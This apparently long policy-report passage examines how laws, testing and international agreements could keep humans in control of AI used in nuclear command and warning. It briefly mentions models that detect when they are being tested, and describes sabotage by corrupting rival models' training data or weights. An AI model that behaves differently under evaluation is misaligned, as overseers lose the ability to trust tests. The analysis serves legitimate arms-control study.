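For a review to be independent, the panel needs outside members with security clearances, the right to see a system working with real data, and permission to report to Congress without Strategic Command's approval. This access creates a real risk for the military, because the panel's findings would show where the arsenal is weak. That risk is a reason to keep the panel small and its detailed report secret, but not to let the command review itself.

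### A program that ranks nuclear options

Suppose Strategic Command buys a program that reads warning data and intelligence, chooses targets for several possible responses, and ranks the responses. Advisers show the ranking to the president. Forty people use the program, and it is not connected to any launch system.

| Rule | Status | Does it reach the program? |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | In force | Almost certainly not, because it covers weapons and this is software for advisers |
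| Section 1638 | In force | Barely, because the president still decides and crews still turn the keys |
| Model assessments under the fiscal 2026 defence act | In force; first assessments due by January 2028 | Not as a "major" system, which needs at least 500 users a year |
| Senate ban on AI launch decisions | June 2026 draft | No, because the program only recommends |
| Senate rules on records and manual control | June 2026 draft | Only if officials treat advice as part of the systems covered |
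| Gillibrand's bill | Proposed | Yes, because the program selects nuclear targets |
| EU AI Act | In force; high-risk duties postponed | No, even if a European army bought the program |
| Fail-safe review | Depends on its terms | Yes, if reviewers may examine decision support |

The program could influence the most important decision a president ever makes without breaking any current rule. The 500-user threshold is a particularly poor measure of danger, because it would require an assessment of a chatbot that helps 50,000 employees with travel claims but might not require one of this program. Basumallik and colleagues also say that some of the most powerful systems may have very few users, and they suggest that Congress ask how the Pentagon will assess them.

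Gillibrand's approval process fits the program best. It also covers "intelligence fusion" for lethal targeting, so it could apply to the software that left six analysts' doubts out of a summary in the invented Baltic crisis. But the Pentagon would have to notify Congress only before it first deployed a *category* of high-consequence AI, so the committees might not be notified if Strategic Command later replaced the program with a less cautious one. In addition, the official who approves the program would work for the Pentagon.

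A ban on using AI for nuclear targeting would be simple, but it might stop useful work, such as checking old target lists against new satellite images. A better rule would let AI find errors in a human plan during peacetime but forbid it from ranking options for a president during an attack.

### Whether the rules would slow a country down

Hegseth would reply that a rival such as China will not wait for American paperwork. If an enemy improves its drones every few weeks and American reviews take a year, soldiers could die because of rules meant to protect them.

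Some rules take much more time than others, though. Logs and off switches take little time once engineers have designed them in. Gillibrand's notice to Congress takes 15 days, and in extraordinary circumstances the Pentagon could send it up to 48 hours after deployment. Directive 3000.09 already allows waivers for urgent needs.

The serious drawback is the delay from testing, which matters more as models change faster. Six weeks of tests take up about 4 per cent of the life of a system that serves for three years, but nearly half the life of a model that its supplier replaces every three months. The Pentagon could shorten the delay by testing only the parts that changed, and it could keep using the old model in the meantime. It would still have to accept that some models are not worth fielding because they will be obsolete before testers learn how they fail.

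The objection is weak for the ranking program. Planners have months to prepare nuclear options in peacetime, and a six-week delay in American software would give an enemy little advantage. The objection is much stronger for defence against drones or malicious software. Waivers are justified there, but they should not become the norm for new weapons. Publishing the number of waivers and the average length of a review would let Congress check whether they had, and whether reviews are as slow as critics assume.

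### Whether anyone can enforce them

The Senate draft would give the main testing job to the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation. Congress created this office in 1983 because it did not trust the armed forces to evaluate their own weapons. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered its staff cut from 94 people to 46, and the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the office's funding by two thirds, according to the Arms Control Association.

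Suppose only 20 military systems use models that change four times a year, and retesting each change takes three testers six weeks. The retests would occupy about 30 people full time, not counting those who test ships and missiles. The Senate's requirement would then lead to either long delays or very short tests. Europe may have a similar problem, as many EU countries missed the August 2025 deadline to name the authorities that enforce the AI Act.

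Testers also need access to a model's weights and training data, which the one unsuccessful team in Marks and colleagues' audit experiment lacked. The Pentagon could require this access for government testers in each purchase contract, while the supplier still wants the sale. The access would help the Pentagon check a product it already depends on, whereas the limits that AI companies set on use do not.

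Completed forms are poor evidence that a rule works. An inspector could instead choose one of the system's recommendations from last month at random and ask the staff to show what data it was based on and who checked it. If they could not do so within a day, the record-keeping rule would have failed. Testers could also submit a system with a known flaw for approval without warning the reviewers. If the reviewers had not refused or changed anything in several years, Congress should ask why.

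The incident repository needs a different test, and inspectors could compare its reports with the system's own logs. Pilots, air traffic controllers and other aviation staff send NASA's confidential reporting scheme roughly 100,000 reports a year, partly because it gives them some protection from punishment for honest mistakes. If a military repository received five reports in its first year, the most likely explanation would be that people were afraid to use it. If the logs recorded 50 times when operators had to stop or override the software, 45 reports would be missing.

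## Whether rival states can rely on each other's limits

Domestic rules bind only the country that adopts them, and officials who want looser rules usually point to rivals that have none. An agreement between rivals would weaken that argument if each side had reason to believe the other was keeping it. Governments have made several promises to keep people in control of nuclear weapons, but all are political statements, not treaties, and none gives other countries a way to check that the promise is being kept.

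### What governments have promised

The United States, Britain and France have made the broadest promise. France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), delivered at the United Nations for all three, commits them to human control and involvement in all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. This covers warning as well as launch, as did the Pentagon's 2022 promise, which used the same words. The three governments did not explain what a person has to do when software has already merged the sensor data.

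China's promise is narrower and covers only "the decision to use nuclear weapons". China made it in a November 2024 statement with the United States, quoted in the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). A leader could keep this promise and still pick the first response on a list ranked by software.

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping may have gone further when they met in Shenzhen in November 2026. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports an interview in which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the agreement in three ways. He said humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. The first version would require a person to take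 part each time a ship's gun fires at an incoming missile, which no navy is likely to accept. A general could satisfy the third by ordering an offensive and letting software choose every target. No written statement released after the talks records the agreement, so outsiders can't tell which version Xi accepted, if any. China's account, that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", is even vaguer.

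Russia has made no matching pledge. It sponsored a UN resolution on AI governance, which a General Assembly committee approved in November 2026 by 79 votes to 57. But Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026) reports that the draft leaves out military uses. Perimeter may be one reason for Moscow's reluctance, since any agreed definition of human control would raise the question of whether the officers in its bunker can stop a launch.

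### The votes and conferences

On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in nuclear command systems. In the resolution, which is not binding, the Assembly demanded human control over these systems and urged nuclear states to publish doctrines that rule out letting AI initiate a decision to use nuclear weapons. It also asked these states to tell other governments, voluntarily, how they put this into practice.

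The vote was 118 to nine, with 44 abstentions. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025), the nine included the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea. China abstained. Mennesson and Harjani (2026) point out in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* that every nuclear weapon state either abstained or voted against.

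The vote exaggerates the disagreement, at least for the three Western powers. They objected that the resolution said too little about AI's possible benefits, and restated their own commitment to human control in the same paragraph. The United States objected more fundamentally to a second resolution, on military AI in general. Klare (2025) reports in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* that it had supported a similar text in 2024 but now feared a "global governance regime" with centralised control over the technology. The American government seems more willing to state a limit than to let anyone else supervise it.

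The 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries have given up nuclear weapons, ended in May without an agreed document, for the third time running. The Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (2026) attributes the failure to references to Iran's nuclear programme on which the United States apparently insisted. Even an agreed document would not have covered AI in nuclear command, because negotiators had already dropped the language on it. InDepthNews (2026) reports that only Russia had opposed that language in earlier drafts.

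In February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries at a summit on responsible military AI in A Coruña, Spain, endorsed a non-binding declaration, but the United States and China did not. In November, talks on autonomous weapons ended with a plan to develop rules by 2028 but no firm commitment to limit the weapons, partly because of Russian opposition, according to AP's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres had asked the delegates for a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions" (Deen, *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, 2026). Even that instrument might not have covered software that only advises a commander.

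### Why software is hard to inspect

The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors could tell them apart by measuring the neutrons they gave off, because the SS-20 carried three nuclear warheads and the SS-25 carried one. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) uses this case to show that AI lacks a physical measurement that experts on both sides would accept.

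An AI model gives off no signal that would show a rival state how it is being used. An inspector who found a language model in a headquarters would learn very little, because the same model can summarise repair reports or rank nuclear targets, depending on the instructions and data it receives. Researchers can partly trace how a model reaches its answers, but Fujimoto and Benz judge these methods too immature to settle a dispute between governments. Testing the model's behaviour might not settle it either, since some recent models can detect when they are being tested.

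Software is also easy to move. Hiding a missile regiment takes trucks, fuel and a place that satellites can't see. Copying a one-terabyte AI model, about the size of a large open one, takes less than 15 minutes over a ten-gigabit connection, and a technician could delete the original before inspectors reached it. Inspectors could record a digital fingerprint of an approved program and check the program against it on their next visit. A match would prove that this copy had not changed, but it would not rule out a different program running elsewhere.

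The closest precedent, the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, is discouraging. It has no formal verification system, partly because the same laboratories and skills serve medicine and weapons. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then ran a huge secret biological weapons programme for nearly twenty years. Fujimoto and Benz expect limits on military AI to be even harder to verify, since private companies develop much of it and it changes quickly.

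Fujimoto and Benz suggest studying whether states could monitor the computing power used for military AI, which can at least be measured. Monitoring might help limit the training of very large models, but it would do little to limit AI in nuclear command, because a program that ranks options for forty users could run on a few servers. Fujimoto and Benz present the link between computing power and military risk as a hypothesis that still needs testing.

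Secrecy is the other obstacle, because an inspector who learns how a warning system recognises missiles also learns how to fool it. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest using an AI inspector that would examine the code on site and report only whether the code complied, though they call the idea speculative. Both sides would have to trust the inspecting model, and each would worry that the other had trained it to overlook something.

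### What rivals could show each other

People are much harder to copy or hide than software, so rivals could learn more from the staff around a system than from its code. Most of the measures below are confidence-building measures, which lower the risk of war through openness or communication without limiting any weapon.

| Measure | What it would reveal | What it would not reveal |
|---|---|---|
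| Exchange of procedures | Which steps need a person, and who can stop an order | Whether staff follow the procedure in a crisis |
| Staffing records | Whether enough trained people are on duty | Whether they examine the evidence or merely approve it |
| Observed exercises | How long people take, and whether they can manage without the software | Whether the wartime system is the same |
| Incident notices | Failures that a government admits | Failures that it hides or has not noticed |
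| Crisis channels | The other side's explanation, within minutes | Whether the explanation is true |

Procedures are the easiest information for rival states to exchange, and exchanging them would force officials to define their terms. The United States and China, for example, could each state in writing which officer must check the result when software classifies an attack as nuclear, and against what evidence. Neither would have to disclose a sensor's range or a code. If one state named no officer, the other would learn that the first may not require a human check.

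Staffing is harder to fake for long. Filling ten posts day and night takes about 50 trained people, allowing for leave and sickness. If each stays for five years, the force has to train ten new people a year. A government that trained only two a year could not credibly claim to keep ten analysts on watch. But these figures would not show how closely the analysts looked at their screens.

Observers at a military exercise could learn more about how officers work with AI warning systems, particularly if the observers chose the timing and supplied a false alarm. They could see whether officers asked for the raw radar track and how the staff coped with the software switched off. The host would probably use its best crew, however. It might also refuse to let a rival watch how its officers assess an attack, so a first exercise could use a fictional warning system. That would still show how officers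 work with AI, but not which systems their country actually uses.

In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to tell each other immediately about any accident that might set off a nuclear weapon, and about unidentified objects on their warning systems. Such a notice helps only if it reaches the people who need it. Norway told Russia in advance about a scientific rocket it launched in January 1995, but the message never reached the radar crews, and President Boris Yeltsin activated his nuclear briefcase. A notice about AI could report that a model had misread a harmless launch, and warn other countries that use similar software. It would also reveal a weakness, so governments might agree to describe the mistake but leave out its technical cause.

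Crisis channels also work only if someone answers. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. In September 2026, according to Axios, Washington announced a dialogue with Beijing on AI and a channel for AI incidents. This is potentially the most useful result of the year's diplomacy.

Fujimoto and Benz cite an argument by the researcher Chris Meserole that a country would find it very difficult to calm things down if a rival mistook an AI accident for an attack. Governments normally use these calls to explain what happened, but after an AI failure even an honest government may not know why its drone fired or be able to promise that it won't happen again. Callers should therefore start with something the other side can check, such as "We have ordered all the drones of this type to land." In the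 first ten minutes, that is more useful than a theory about the training data, because the other side can watch the drones land.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that states will keep promises about the most advanced AI without a threat behind them. Their alternative is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, a name modelled on the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. It concerns projects to build superintelligence, not everyday military software, and the argument runs as follows:

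1. A state that races far ahead in AI endangers its rivals either way. If it keeps control of the AI it can dominate them, and if it loses control everyone is at risk.
2. Rivals will therefore try to stop such a project before it succeeds.
3. They have the means. They can spy on developers, corrupt training data or model weights, attack a data centre's cooling or power supply through its computers, and as a last resort bomb it.
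4. Each state knows this, so it expects rivals to disable any bid for dominance and has little reason to make one.

Hendrycks and colleagues think this already describes relations between the AI powers. They dismiss a voluntary moratorium because armed forces want the abilities it would forbid and nobody could verify compliance.

Knowing when to strike is difficult. Nuclear retaliation follows an explosion, which is hard to miss, whereas sabotage has to come before the dangerous event, so it depends on intelligence about what a rival might be training. Suppose one of 40 large data centres houses a dangerous project. If spies recognise it 90 per cent of the time but wrongly suspect 5 per cent of the others, about two thirds of the sites they flag will be harmless. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that the threat of attack gives states leverage to demand inspections, so they don't have to rely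 on spying alone. Their reply is reasonable, but it brings back the verification problem they raise against a moratorium.

Sabotage could also start a war. The victim of a cyberattack on a power station may not know that the attacker only wants to stop a training run. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to make the steps of escalation clear in advance, prefer cyberattacks to bombs, and build data centres far from cities. These measures would limit the deaths from a strike, and perhaps the misunderstandings. But the mildest attacks work by staying hidden, and they cannot deter a developer who blames a spoiled training run on faulty chips.

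A state might try to protect its project instead. Hendrycks and colleagues answer that burying a data centre would take three to five times as long as building a normal one and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and that spies and insiders could still get in. This argument is convincing for one enormous site, but less so if developers learn to train powerful models on fewer chips or across scattered sites. Sabotaging a data centre also would not remove copies of a model already stored elsewhere. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that AI development may become less centralised, and hope that AI inspectors would help in that case.

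Even if the threat works, it would not keep people in charge of existing strategic assets, since a country can automate its missile warning with a model that nobody would call superintelligent. The threat might also make those assets less safe. If the sabotaged data centre also served a military headquarters, or the corrupted model was also used for warning or planning, the victim could lose some of its information about what was happening and suspect that a first strike was coming. States that rely on this kind of deterrence therefore have an extra reason to keep nuclear command separate from commercial models and data centres, and to tell each other that they have done so.

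Hendrycks and colleagues see the standoff as a way to gain time, during which states would have an incentive to accept more openness. They do not expect it to last for decades. Stuxnet, which they cite as a model for covert sabotage, gained some time, but Iran replaced the wrecked centrifuges and later enriched far more uranium.

### Modest measures or binding limits

Supporters of modest measures argue that governments can't yet negotiate anything stronger. Fujimoto and Benz write that the time for AI arms control "may not be now", because countries are still working out what they want from the technology, but that they can begin exchanging information in the meantime. The political timing is also bad: New START, the last treaty limiting the two largest nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026, even though it covered missiles and bombers that each side could count. Voluntary measures also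 let each government decide what to show, and some critics of arms control argue that openness can expose weaknesses for an enemy to exploit.

That freedom is also their main fault, because a government can stop sharing information when tension rises, just when its rival most needs it. Kimball calls the human-in-the-loop principle necessary but insufficient, since states have no agreed definitions and no way to hold one another to account. He wants the major nuclear states to make a formal commitment, ideally a binding one, and to hold technical talks on automatic "firebreaks" that would stop AI actions from leading to nuclear escalation. Negotiating a treaty would also force officials to settle which of Bessent's three versions they meant, and the result would be harder for the next president to disregard.

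The better approach depends on how much a state would gain by cheating. As long as its submarines can retaliate, the United States has no reason to let software launch its missiles merely because Russia does, so it would keep its own limit even if it could not verify Russia's. Fujimoto and Benz argue that a country may want its adversary to keep people in command, because it would rather face human officers than a machine that pursues military aims without compassion. A binding ban on AI launch authority therefore seems worth signing even without inspectors. States that fear losing their leaders in a first strike, such as North Korea, would be the hardest to persuade.

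If rival states agreed not to use AI to find each other's submarines or mobile missile launchers, a state that cheated might gain the ability to destroy its rival's whole deterrent, and the rival would discover this too late. Without good verification, such a treaty could leave the honest side worse off than no treaty.

Advice to leaders falls somewhere between the two. A state that secretly let software rank its nuclear options would gain a few minutes at most and would itself bear the risk of bad advice. But there is no agreed line between summarising evidence and recommending a response. Exchanging procedures and holding joint exercises could help officials find wording precise enough for a treaty.

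### Signs that a promise is being kept

The first sign would be one agreed sentence, published in English and Chinese. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December 2026, and they could easily publish it then if Bessent's account is right. Publishing nothing would suggest that the two sides never agreed on the words, but not that either had automated anything.

After that, actions that cost money would be more convincing than further statements. A government that meant to keep people in charge would go on paying for analysts, training them and practising without the software for years, even when an automatic system looked cheaper. Foreign intelligence services can follow some of this through budgets, training schools and visible exercises. They can also compare incident notices with their own observations. If Russia detected six unexplained American alerts in a year through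 its satellites and listening posts but received a notice about only one, it would have little reason to trust the American promise to report incidents.

Exercises need more repetition than diplomats might expect. If crews caught a planted false alarm in ten exercises out of ten, their true failure rate could still be as high as about one in four. Fifty successes in a row would lower that upper limit to about 6 per cent. That would take fifty years at one exercise a year, but only a few years if both countries ran them monthly. Observers would also need to choose the crews at random.

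A state could gather evidence from a rival's reaction times without the rival's permission. If the rival's forces repeatedly changed their alert level 20 seconds after a neighbour's test launch, no officer could have weighed the warning first. The speed might come from software that decides or from a fixed order to raise the alert after any launch, and the state could ask which through the crisis channel. A ten-minute delay would be much weaker evidence that an officer had made the decision, because engineers can easily make a program wait.
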